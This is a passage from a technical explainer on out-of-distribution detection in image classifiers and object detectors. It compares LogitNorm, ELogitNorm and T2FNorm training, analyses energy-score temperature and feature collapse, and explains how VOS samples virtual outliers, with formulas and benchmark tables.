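Rescaling does not necessarily harm detection either. With more than two classes, it can change the order of the scores, because the temperature affects how much the lower-ranked classes count. In Regmi and colleagues' LogitNorm networks, temperature scaling lowered average FPR95 from 22.9% to 22.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.6% to 61.0% on CIFAR-100.

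### Why energy falls behind

Wei and colleagues also tried ODIN, energy and GradNorm, a post-hoc score based on the size of gradients in the network. The table gives average FPR95 over the six test sets. The paper reports two slightly different CIFAR-100 figures for LogitNorm with softmax confidence, one given above and the other in the table.

| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
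|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49.52 | 15.65 | 79.82 | 58.35 |
| ODIN | 40.32 | 12.95 | 70.71 | 58.13 |
| Energy | 26.82 | 19.14 | 70.87 | 65.46 |
| GradNorm | 58.98 | 17.78 | 87.01 | 61.89 |

LogitNorm improved all four scores. But the headline 34-point reduction in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is relative to cross-entropy training with softmax confidence, one of the weaker scores for a network trained that way. With the energy score, the cross-entropy network already had an FPR95 of 26.82%, so retraining with LogitNorm and switching to softmax confidence would have lowered it by 11 points.

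The order of the scores also changed. With cross-entropy, energy was far better than softmax confidence. With LogitNorm, it was worse, even though Wei and colleagues had adjusted it. They used the general form of the energy score, which has its own temperature $T$:

$$-E_T(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k/T}$$

The energy score's temperature $T$ is usually 1, but the LogitNorm experiments use 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The lower temperatures are needed because LogitNorm's logit vectors are short, with average lengths of 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for SVHN images. If two ten-class vectors with these lengths each have one high logit and nine equal lower ones that sum with it to zero, their negative energies at $T = 1$ are 2.47 and 2.32. Most of each score is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, the score of a vector of zeros. At $T = 0.1$, the scores are 1.40 and 0.47, close to the largest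 logit in each vector.

At $T = 1$, adding 0.2 to all ten logits of the SVHN image would overcome the 0.15 gap and raise its energy score above that of the CIFAR-10 image, but its softmax confidence would not change. This sensitivity to shifts shared by all the logits may also explain why energy still performed worse than softmax confidence after the adjustment.

The rerun by Regmi and colleagues used the energy score without a tuned temperature, and LogitNorm made detection worse. Average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 34.5% with cross-entropy to 55.3% with LogitNorm, and for the DenseNet it rose from 30.3% to 73.9%. On the same networks, LogitNorm improved ODIN's FPR95 from 38.8% to 20.4%. ODIN ends in a softmax, so it ignores any shift shared by all the logits. This pattern fits well with a mismatch between LogitNorm's short logits and the fixed temperature, so a poor energy score result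 alone does not show that a LogitNorm network has worse features.

### Feature collapse

Ding and colleagues nevertheless argue that the features get worse. The version of their paper presented in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, describes two kinds of feature collapse. In dimensional collapse, the feature vectors vary along only a few directions, and in origin collapse, the features of OOD inputs cluster near zero.

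To measure dimensional collapse, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which gives each image a feature vector of 512 numbers. They then computed the covariance matrix of these vectors over the training images:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^{\top}$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $\bar z$ is the average of these vectors. The singular values of $C$, which equal its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, measure how much the features vary along 512 perpendicular directions. With LogitNorm, several of the small values approached zero.

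Ding and colleagues compare whole spectra on a plot, but a single number can also express how concentrated a spectrum is. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) uses two such measures, effective rank and the participation ratio:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If features vary along four directions, each with a variance of 2.5, the effective rank and participation ratio are both 4. If the variances are instead 9.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is the same, but the effective rank falls to 1.06 and the participation ratio to 1.13. The features still consist of four numbers, but almost all their variation lies along one direction.

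Other loss functions can also leave many singular values near zero. Classifiers trained for long enough tend towards neural collapse, which *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) describes in the layer before the logits. The features of each class converge on the class average, and the averages spread out as evenly as possible around their common centre. Ten evenly spread averages span nine dimensions, so a perfectly collapsed network with 512 features would have nine equal singular values and 503 zeros, whatever loss function it was trained with. The spectrum alone cannot distinguish this common effect from a loss of information specific to LogitNorm, so the comparison with cross-entropy under the same training schedule matters more than the small values.

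To examine origin collapse, Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with only two features, so they could plot the feature vectors directly. House numbers from SVHN landed nearer the origin than CIFAR-10 images did. This happens even with cross-entropy, but they argue that LogitNorm encourages it, and support this with a bound that links logit length to feature length.

The logits are $f = W^{\top}z + b$, where $W$ holds one column of weights per class and $b$ holds the biases. The singular values of $W$ describe how much the last layer can stretch a feature vector. If $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest, then

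$$\sigma_{\min}\|z\| - \|b\| \;\le\; \|f\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\|z\| + \|b\|$$

In the networks examined, the length of the bias vector $b$ was only about 2% to 4% of $\sigma_{\max}$, so the biases matter little. If the singular values are also similar to each other, $\|f\|$ is roughly a constant times $\|z\|$, so dividing by the logit norm is roughly the same as dividing by the length of the feature vector.

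The upper bound always holds, but the lower one does not when features outnumber classes. With 512 features and ten classes, many feature vectors are perpendicular to all ten columns of $W$. The logits of such a vector equal the biases, whatever its length. The rough proportionality is therefore observed in trained networks but not mathematically guaranteed. Separate measurements by Regmi and colleagues support it. In their LogitNorm network for CIFAR-10, the average logit norm was 1.04 times the average feature norm for ID inputs and 1.16 times for OOD inputs.

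The inference from proportionality to collapse is weaker, because a shorter vector does not lower LogitNorm's loss. Weight decay is still the more likely cause of the shrinkage.

Dimensional collapse should matter most for scores that measure distance between feature vectors. KNN, for example, measures the distance from an input's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. If an unfamiliar animal differs from the known classes mainly in directions that the network has flattened, its features land among the familiar ones, so the distance is small. KNN also scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distance, which removes the difference in length that LogitNorm creates. The Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation along each direction by the variation there, so slight noise in a direction with almost no variation can produce a large distance.

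Feature length does not always help a distance-based score. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that scaling features to length 1 made the Mahalanobis score more reliable. The claim that LogitNorm harms distance-based scores is also still mostly a prediction, because Ding and colleagues report no result for LogitNorm with KNN.

### ELogitNorm

Their remedy, extended logit normalisation or ELogitNorm, replaces the logit norm with the feature vector's average distance to the decision boundaries. The boundary between the predicted class $p$ and another class $i$ consists of all feature vectors that give both classes the same logit. The formula for the distance from a point to a plane gives the distance to each boundary, and $D(z)$ is the average over the $K-1$ other classes:

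$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne p} \frac{\left|(w_p - w_i)^{\top}z + (b_p - b_i)\right|}{\|w_p - w_i\|}$$

The numerator is simply the gap between the two logits, $f_p - f_i$. The loss is cross-entropy on the logits divided by this distance:

$$L_{\text{ELogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/D(z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k/D(z)}}$$

In the earlier example, the logits were 2 for car, 5 for pedestrian and 1 for stop sign. If the pedestrian weights lie at a distance of 2 from the car weights and 4 from the stop-sign weights, the distances to the two boundaries are 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/4 = 1, and their average, $D(z)$, is 1.25. Dividing the logits by $D(z)$ gives 1.6, 4 and 0.8, which softmax turns into a probability of 88% for pedestrian. If the logits double while the weights stay the same, $D(z)$ doubles too and the probability remains 88%. With ELogitNorm, as with LogitNorm, training therefore can't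 reduce the loss just by scaling up the logits.

The formula has no $\tau$ because the weights of the last layer set the scale. Suppose all the weight vectors are the same distance $\omega$ apart. Then $D(z)$ is the average logit gap divided by $\omega$, so dividing the logits by $D(z)$ makes the average gap exactly $\omega$. With ten classes and equal gaps, the network gives the predicted class a probability of 99% when $\omega$ is about 6.8. With LogitNorm, a developer must choose in advance how sharp the probabilities can be, whereas with ELogitNorm the sharpness changes with the weights. Settings that affect the weights, such as weight decay, probably still influence it.

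Ding and colleagues estimate that, for a ResNet-18, the extra computation is 9% to 10% of the work of a training step with 1,000 classes and less than 1% with 100 classes. Unlike the formula, their published code averages over all $K$ classes and counts the predicted class's distance as zero, which makes $D(z)$ 10% smaller when there are ten classes.

Ding and colleagues explain the benefit by where each divisor reaches zero. ELogitNorm's divisor, $D(z)$, is zero wherever all the logits are equal, which for 512 features and ten classes is a flat region of 503 dimensions. They argue that LogitNorm's divisor is zero only at the origin, so features collapse to a single point. But this argument replaces $\|f\|$, the divisor LogitNorm actually uses, with $\|z\|$. $\|f\|$ is zero wherever all ten logits are zero, and ten independent equations in 512 unknowns leave a region of 502 dimensions. The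 two regions differ by only one dimension, which cannot explain much of the benefit. The remaining evidence for ELogitNorm is its measured spectrum, which was more even than LogitNorm's, and its benchmark results.

Those results come from the OpenOOD benchmark, with three training runs per setting. The networks were ResNet-18s, except for the full ImageNet, where Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes. The table shows AUROC in percent, using softmax confidence as the score.

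| Known classes | OOD group | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 92.33 | 92.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 96.74 | 96.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 | 78.47 | 79.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 81.53 | 84.51 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 | 82.66 | 83.06 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 | 93.04 | 93.58 |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.02 | 74.62 | 76.88 |
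| ImageNet | Far | 85.23 | 91.54 | 93.19 |

ELogitNorm beat LogitNorm in seven of the eight comparisons and practically tied in the other. The improvement was under one point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and between one and three points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ELogitNorm also recovered most of the accuracy that LogitNorm lost relative to cross-entropy. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.47% for cross-entropy, 77.37% for ELogitNorm and 76.06% for LogitNorm. With each method's own divisor applied, calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 1.8% for ELogitNorm and 4.1% for LogitNorm.

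The main claim for ELogitNorm is that it works with many scores. Ding and colleagues tested it with softmax confidence and five other scores: KNN, ReAct, SCALE, GEN and fDBD. ReAct clips unusually large features, and SCALE rescales each feature vector before computing the logits. GEN measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are, and fDBD measures distance to the decision boundaries. The table shows how many points of AUROC each score gained or lost when ELogitNorm replaced cross-entropy.

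| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | +4.86 / +5.95 | −0.59 / +6.75 | −0.28 / +3.45 |
| ReAct | +5.20 / +6.36 | −2.73 / +4.65 | −3.31 / +0.79 |
| GEN | +4.22 / +5.38 | −2.33 / +4.92 | −1.95 / +1.45 |
| SCALE | +9.74 / +10.48 | −2.13 / +3.50 | −4.00 / +1.23 |
| KNN | +1.92 / +3.64 | −0.06 / +0.44 | +1.16 / +2.92 |
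| fDBD | +1.26 / +3.73 | −1.70 / +5.26 | +0.13 / 0.00 |

No score got worse on far-OOD images, but on near-OOD images all six got worse for CIFAR-100 and four of the six got worse for ImageNet-200. The paper's supplement describes the ELogitNorm versions as consistently better on both groups, which its own figures contradict. In reply to reviewers, Ding and colleagues call the decline on near-OOD images an unresolved problem for all methods that change training.

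KNN and fDBD, the two scores based on distances in feature space, were the only ones that improved with ELogitNorm on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200. That fits the idea that ELogitNorm keeps more useful variation in the features. On far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, KNN with ELogitNorm had an AUROC of 96.08%, compared with 90.66% for CIDER, a training method designed for distance-based scores.

LogitNorm reportedly degrades badly with ReAct, while ELogitNorm does not. Collapse is one possible cause, but the temperature mismatch could also affect ReAct and SCALE, which normally end in an energy score. Calibration figures from the same paper suggest that the mismatch is smaller for ELogitNorm. With raw logits on CIFAR-10, calibration error was 58.7% for LogitNorm and 26.7% for ELogitNorm. Both networks were about 94% accurate, so average confidence was roughly 36% for LogitNorm and 68% for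 ELogitNorm. ELogitNorm's raw logits must be farther apart, which suits an energy score at $T = 1$. A comparison with $T$ adjusted for each network would show how much of the advantage comes from better features.

### T2FNorm

Regmi and colleagues moved the normalisation one step earlier in the network. Their method, T2FNorm, scales each feature vector to a fixed length during training, before the last layer computes the logits:

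$$f_{\text{train}} = W^{\top}\frac{z}{\tau\|z\|} + b, \qquad f_{\text{score}} = W^{\top}\frac{z}{\tau} + b$$

The network trains with ordinary cross-entropy on $f_{\text{train}}$ and uses the same normalised features to choose a class. Only the OOD score uses $f_{\text{score}}$, which omits the division by $\|z\|$, much as LogitNorm computes its score from the raw logits. All the experiments used a temperature of 0.1.

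The T2FNorm paper reports that LogitNorm produces a last layer with small, even weights. For CIFAR-10, the positive weights averaged 0.032 with LogitNorm, 0.107 with cross-entropy and 0.283 with T2FNorm. The paper argues that even weights let features irrelevant to a class contribute to its logit, which makes the logits of OOD inputs less predictable. T2FNorm normalises the features instead, which lets the last layer give a few features large weights.

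The next table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over three networks and nine OOD test sets. DICE removes the least important weights of the last layer and then computes the energy score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-10, T2FNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.9 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 77.1 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
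| ODIN | 87.3 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| GradNorm | 67.3 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 64.2 | 75.6 | 82.8 |
| DICE | 89.1 | 92.5 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 76.9 | 83.5 |
| Energy | 92.0 | 86.7 | 96.2 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 83.6 |

With softmax confidence, T2FNorm is only slightly better than LogitNorm, but the choice of score hardly matters with T2FNorm. On CIFAR-10, results for the five scores range from 95.6% to 96.5% with T2FNorm and from 86.7% to 96.1% with LogitNorm. ReAct also works well after T2FNorm training, with FPR95 on CIFAR-10 falling from 41.58% to 18.54% for a ResNet-18. These results show that T2FNorm is compatible with other post-hoc methods, although Ding and colleagues state that this has not been shown.

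Some of the difference in the energy row may again come from the temperature. T2FNorm's scoring formula divides the features by 0.1, which increases the average length of the feature vectors entering the last layer from 0.90 to 9 for ID inputs and from 0.15 to 1.5 for OOD inputs. The network was trained on vectors of length 10, so the ID logits are about the same size as in training. LogitNorm's scoring has no such factor. Setting $T = 0.1$ in the energy score would multiply LogitNorm's logits by ten, as Wei and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.

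Regmi and colleagues also tested where in the network T2FNorm should normalise, by normalising the output of each of ResNet-18's four main blocks in turn. Normalising after the last block gave an average FPR95 of 19.7% on CIFAR-10, while normalising after an earlier one gave between 80.7% and 96.6%, worse than the 53.4% of cross-entropy. They also tried penalising feature length instead of normalising, which failed in the same way as the penalty on logits. It shortened ID and OOD features almost equally, to 3.0 and 2.8, and AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.1%.

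Regmi and colleagues tested only networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and warn that the results may not carry over to larger images.

### Other evidence on collapse

The T2FNorm experiments are directly relevant to the claim that origin collapse is harmful. The table gives average feature norms for ResNet-18 networks with SVHN as the OOD set, and FPR95 over all nine OOD sets using softmax confidence.

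| Known classes | Training | ID norm | OOD norm | Ratio | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 11.83 | 10.32 | 1.15 | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm | 1.63 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2.88 | 68.2% |

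On both datasets, detection improved as the OOD features moved closer to the origin and the ratio between the norms grew. LogitNorm's ratio is much smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which fits its smaller gain there. At least for softmax confidence, crowding near the origin seems more likely to be how these methods succeed than a defect. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* offers a complementary explanation, that the features of known classes must be long enough to spread out around their common centre, while those of unfamiliar inputs need not be.

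Evidence on dimensional collapse is more mixed, and most of it concerns neural collapse in networks that did not use LogitNorm. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that stronger neural collapse in a layer improved OOD detection but made the features less useful for generalising to new data. They concluded that one set of features cannot serve both purposes, and they controlled the degree of collapse separately in different layers. If the same holds for LogitNorm, some concentration of the features could help detection.

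*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports the opposite for CenterLoss, an additional loss that pulls each class's features towards their average. Making the clusters tighter harmed detection. The same paper recommends normalising the feature vector, although it says that this also causes early neural collapse. Detection may therefore depend more on how the features become compact than on how compact they are.

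Other work finds the problem in ordinary training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a severe loss of effective rank in networks trained on images from a single domain. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that detectors miss simple geometric differences because variation is concentrated under neural collapse. Both papers support the idea that flattened features can hide unfamiliar inputs, but neither identifies LogitNorm as the cause.

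*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), a benchmark for networks that learn new classes in stages, tested LogitNorm more directly. It found that LogitNorm training helped ReAct and DICE, whereas Ding and colleagues saw ReAct deteriorate. ReAct and DICE still performed worse than softmax confidence, ODIN and the largest raw logit. Both studies may be right, since they trained their networks very differently, and together they suggest that LogitNorm's trouble with ReAct depends on the training setup. Applying KNN to LogitNorm and cross-entropy networks with known feature spectra would test the collapse claim more clearly, because KNN uses neither the logits nor an energy temperature.

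## How VOS makes virtual outliers and trains against them

LogitNorm changes how a network learns its known classes but doesn't train it on anything unfamiliar. VOS adds stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs during training. It fits a simple statistical model to the feature vectors of each class and samples unlikely vectors from that model. An extra loss term then trains the network to separate the energies of these virtual outliers from those of real training examples. Du and colleagues describe the method for object detectors, which have a feature vector for each detected object. The steps are the same for a classifier, which has one feature vector per image.

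### A Gaussian for each class

VOS keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, because a network's features change with every training step and recomputing them for the whole training set each time would be far too slow. At each step, the vectors from the current batch join the queues of their classes and replace an equal number of old ones.

Du and colleagues used queues of 1,000 vectors per class for PASCAL VOC, which contains photographs of everyday objects in 20 classes. For the driving images of BDD-100k they used 300, because some classes have few labelled objects. They also set the queue size to 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, so each queue is completely replaced about five times per epoch. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a queue of the same size would span two epochs and mix features from noticeably different versions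 of the network.

From the queues, VOS computes the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\hat\mu_k)(z_i-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}$$

Here $z_i$ is a feature vector, $N_k$ is the number of vectors in the queue of class $k$, and $N$ is the total across all classes. VOS assumes that the features of class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat\mu_k$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, so each class forms a cloud with its own centre but the same size, shape and orientation as the others.

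Sharing one covariance matrix across classes makes the estimate feasible. The detector's feature vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but a covariance matrix computed from 300 vectors can capture variation along at most 299 directions, and one computed from 1,000 vectors at most 999. A separate matrix for each class would therefore miss variation along some directions. The ten classes of BDD-100k together supply 3,000 vectors.

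The pytorch-ood library contains a compact version of the method, adapted from the CIFAR training script. Its *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos* adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction, so the standard deviation never falls below 0.01. This keeps the Gaussian usable even if the features hardly vary along some directions.

VOS assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, but there is little direct evidence for this. Du and colleagues support it with a two-dimensional plot in which the features of ten PASCAL VOC classes form separate clusters. Such a plot can show that the classes are distinct, but not that each class's features are Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions. In a Wide ResNet, the fit cannot be exact, because the features are averages of ReLU outputs and so are never negative, whereas a Gaussian gives some probability to negative values. Some virtual outliers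 may therefore be feature vectors that no image could produce.

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) object in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that real anomalies often have more structure than a simple distribution can capture. They add that if the feature space doesn't separate familiar and unfamiliar regions well, the virtual outliers may overlap with normal examples or fall in irrelevant regions. *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) drops the Gaussian assumption, which it calls "a strong and restrictive assumption that might not hold in reality".

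### Keeping the least likely draws

VOS samples feature vectors $v$ from each class's Gaussian and keeps those whose probability density is below a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\hat\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}(v-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)\right) < \epsilon$$

Du and colleagues select outliers by rank instead of setting the density threshold $\epsilon$ directly. They make 10,000 draws per class and keep the $t$ least likely ones, with $t=1$ in all their main experiments. Choosing $\epsilon$ directly would be awkward because the density at a typical draw is about $10^{-79}$ when the number of features $m$ is 128 and each has unit variance, and this figure changes with the covariance.

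Only the exponent in the formula varies between draws from the same class. The least likely draw is therefore the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance from the class mean:

$$d_k(v) = \sqrt{(v-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)}$$

This is ordinary distance after rescaling the feature space so that the class has a variance of 1 in every direction. In these units a Gaussian cloud is round, so all directions are equally likely. Drawing 10,000 vectors and keeping the farthest therefore amounts to picking a random direction and going a certain distance along it.

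A virtual outlier has no picture behind it, so it skips the earlier layers and enters the network at the last one, which computes its logits as $f(v) = W^{\top}v$. The whole step looks like this:

```
# one training step with virtual outliers
z = features(images)
f = last_layer(z)
update_queues(z, labels)             # newest in, oldest out

for k in classes:
    mu[k] = mean(queue[k])
Sigma = shared_covariance(queue, mu)

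for k in classes:
    draws = sample_gaussian(mu[k], Sigma, 10000)
    v[k] = least_likely(draws)

loss = cross_entropy(f, labels)
loss += beta * uncertainty_loss(energy(f), energy(last_layer(v)))
update_weights(loss)
```

In pytorch-ood's version, the queues store plain numbers with no link back to the layers that produced them. The outliers' part of the loss can therefore adjust the last layer and the small components that process the energy, but not the earlier layers. Those layers learn only from the loss on real images, so VOS reshapes the features by changing where the network maps familiar inputs.

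### Which boundary the outliers are near

Du and colleagues write that a small enough $\epsilon$ puts the outliers "near class boundary". The boundary here is the outer edge of a single class's cloud, not the decision boundary between two classes, such as features halfway between a car and a truck. This is because VOS samples outliers for each class without using the positions of the other classes. An outlier for the car class lies at the outer edge of the car cloud in a random direction, which may be towards trucks or away from every other class.

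The outer edge is the border that matters for detection, because it separates the inputs the network has learned to recognise as cars from everything else. Du and colleagues plot the outliers for the class "person", which lie around the edge of that class's cluster. They argue that outliers at the edge produce a compact border, whereas distant ones are too easy to distinguish for the network to learn much from them.

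The sampling rule does not prevent a virtual outlier for one class from falling inside another. If car and truck features overlap, a feature that is unlikely for a car can be ordinary for a truck, and the loss will then train the classifier to treat it as unknown.

### How far out they lie

If the Gaussian assumption holds, the outliers' distance from the class mean can be calculated without training a network, because the squared Mahalanobis distance of a Gaussian draw follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) uses the same fact to analyse a different kind of artificial outlier. The table gives the median distance and the distance that one draw in 10,000 exceeds, which is roughly the distance of the farthest of 10,000 draws. The feature sizes in the last three rows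 come from *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024), which lists them for common networks.

| Features | Example | Typical draw | Farthest of 10,000 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Toy plot | 1.2 | 4.3 | 265% |
| 128 | Wide ResNet-40 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 24% |
| 512 | ResNet-34 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 12% |
| 1,024 | Faster R-CNN | 32.0 | 34.7 | 8% |

In two dimensions, the farthest draw is well outside the cloud, as diagrams of VOS usually show. When the number of dimensions $m$ is large, hardly any draws fall near the mean, and most lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{m}$ away from it, because the squared distance is a sum of many small contributions that average out. The shell's thickness barely changes as $m$ grows, so the farthest draw stays about 2.7 units beyond the typical one. This margin becomes smaller relative to the shell's radius, which keeps growing.

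With 128 features, 95% of ordinary draws lie between 9.9 and 12.7 units from the mean, and the virtual outlier lies only a little farther out, at 14.0. Because of how VOS selects the outlier, about one real feature vector in 10,000 should lie at least as far out, or around five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

Because a virtual outlier is displaced in a random direction, usually little of the displacement is towards or away from any one other class. An outlier at 14.0 typically moves only about 1.2 units along the line between its class mean and another's. This is another reason to think of the outliers as lying around a class rather than between classes.

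Energy reflects even less of this displacement. For CIFAR-10, the last layer maps 128 features to ten logits, so moving along the remaining 118 directions leaves the energy unchanged. Isaac-Medina and colleagues call this the null space vulnerability.

We can estimate how hard the resulting task is by combining their observation with the chi-squared calculation. In the ten directions that affect the logits, an ordinary draw is typically 3.2 units from its class mean and a virtual outlier 3.9. About one ordinary draw in eight is at least 3.9 units away. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the best possible score based on the ten logits would rank a virtual outlier as less familiar than an ordinary vector of the same class only about 75% of the time. No choice of last-layer weights could improve on that. With 100 classes, only 28 directions are hidden, so the task is easier.

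Measurements on trained networks support this. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, plotted the features of a VOS network trained on CIFAR-10 and found virtual outliers both at the edges of the class regions and inside them. The outliers' energies overlapped more with those of CIFAR-10 images than with those of house numbers from SVHN, the real OOD set in that test. Jung and colleagues were proposing a rival method that places outliers farther away, and two-dimensional plots can make a vector at the edge of a region appear to be inside it. The energy overlap is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the features are plotted.

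VOS is meant to produce some overlap between the virtual outliers and the known classes, since outliers close to those classes should teach the classifier a tighter border. Their exact placement may not matter very much. When Du and colleagues used plain Gaussian noise as the outlier features, the AUROC was 85.98%, compared with 88.70% for VOS.

### The uncertainty loss

VOS separates real and virtual features by their energy, which for a detector takes a slightly more general form:

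$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, e^{f_k}$$

The weights $w_k$ are learned, and setting them all to 1 gives the ordinary energy score. Since $w_k e^{f_k} = e^{f_k + \log w_k}$, each weight effectively adds a constant to one class's logit, which can compensate for classes that tend to receive larger logits regardless of the image. In a BDD-100k detector, the learned weights followed the number of training objects in each class.

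Du and colleagues present energy as a substitute for the probability density of the input, $p(x)$, which is hard to estimate directly. Treating $e^{f_k}$ as an unnormalised joint probability of the input and class $k$, and summing over the classes, gives $\log p(x) = -E(x) + \text{constant}$. Cross-entropy alone does not justify this interpretation, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the cross-entropy.

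The extra loss trains this shared level. The entries of cross-entropy's gradient, $p - e_y$, sum to zero, so cross-entropy doesn't push the logits up or down overall. The entries of the ordinary energy's gradient, $-p$, sum to −1, so lowering an image's energy raises its logits overall, and raising an outlier's energy lowers them. LogitNorm instead makes the length of the logit vector informative.

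The first version of the objective in the paper is a count of cases on either side of zero energy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathbb{1}\{E(v) > 0\} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{1}\{E(x) \le 0\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The stated aim is positive energy for outliers and negative energy for ID data, so this expression counts the correct cases, and minimising it would train the network to get both wrong. A loss should count the errors, with both inequalities reversed. Du reprints the expression unchanged in his 2025 dissertation. The slip has no practical effect, because a count has no useful gradient and VOS actually trains with a smooth logistic loss that has the intended direction:

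$$L_{\text{uncertainty}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\phi(E(x))}\right)\right]$$

The function $\phi$ is a very small network that takes the energy, a single number, and returns another number. The first term is small when $\phi$ is large and positive for outliers, and the second is small when $\phi$ is large and negative for ID examples. Together, the two terms form the standard loss for a two-way classifier whose only input is the energy.

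Suppose an ID example has an energy of −5, an outlier has −4, and $\phi(E) = E + 4.5$. Then $\phi$ is −0.5 for the ID example and 0.5 for the outlier. Each term of the loss is about 0.47, and each vector has a 62% probability of belonging to its correct group. If training moves the energies to −6 and −3, each term falls to about 0.20 and the probabilities rise to 82%. Both energies are negative throughout, but the loss can still separate them because the learned function replaces the threshold of zero in the first version of the objective with its own, which is −4.5 in this example.

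When $\phi$ rises with energy, the loss lowers the energy of ID examples and raises that of outliers. But $\phi$ is learned, and the formula doesn't force it to rise. Karzanov and Detyniecki write the same loss with the sign of $\phi$ reversed, and the two versions are equivalent because $\phi$ can learn either sign. The loss therefore requires only that the two groups have different energies. Cross-entropy training before the outliers are introduced probably determines which group gets the lower energy, since it tends to give familiar inputs a large top logit and hence a low energy.

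The formula averages over outliers and ID examples separately, so both groups have equal weight. The pytorch-ood version instead puts all the energies into a single cross-entropy. With ten classes, one outlier per class and a batch of 128 images, outliers account for 10 of its 138 terms.

The full training loss for a classifier is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\, L_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

with $\beta = 0.1$. For a detector, $L$ also includes the usual loss for the position of the bounding boxes.

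Du and colleagues compared this loss with three alternatives. The first, the squared hinge loss that Liu and colleagues had used with energy, penalises ID examples whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another. The second fixes all the weights $w_k$ at 1. The third treats the virtual outliers as an extra class. The next table gives results for Faster R-CNN with unfamiliar objects from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the detector finds and labels the known objects, and higher is better.

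| Loss | PASCAL VOC: FPR95 | AUROC | mAP | BDD-100k: FPR95 | AUROC | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 47.53 | 88.70 | 48.9 | 44.27 | 86.87 | 31.3 |
| Squared hinge | 49.75 | 87.90 | 46.5 | 54.29 | 83.47 | 29.5 |
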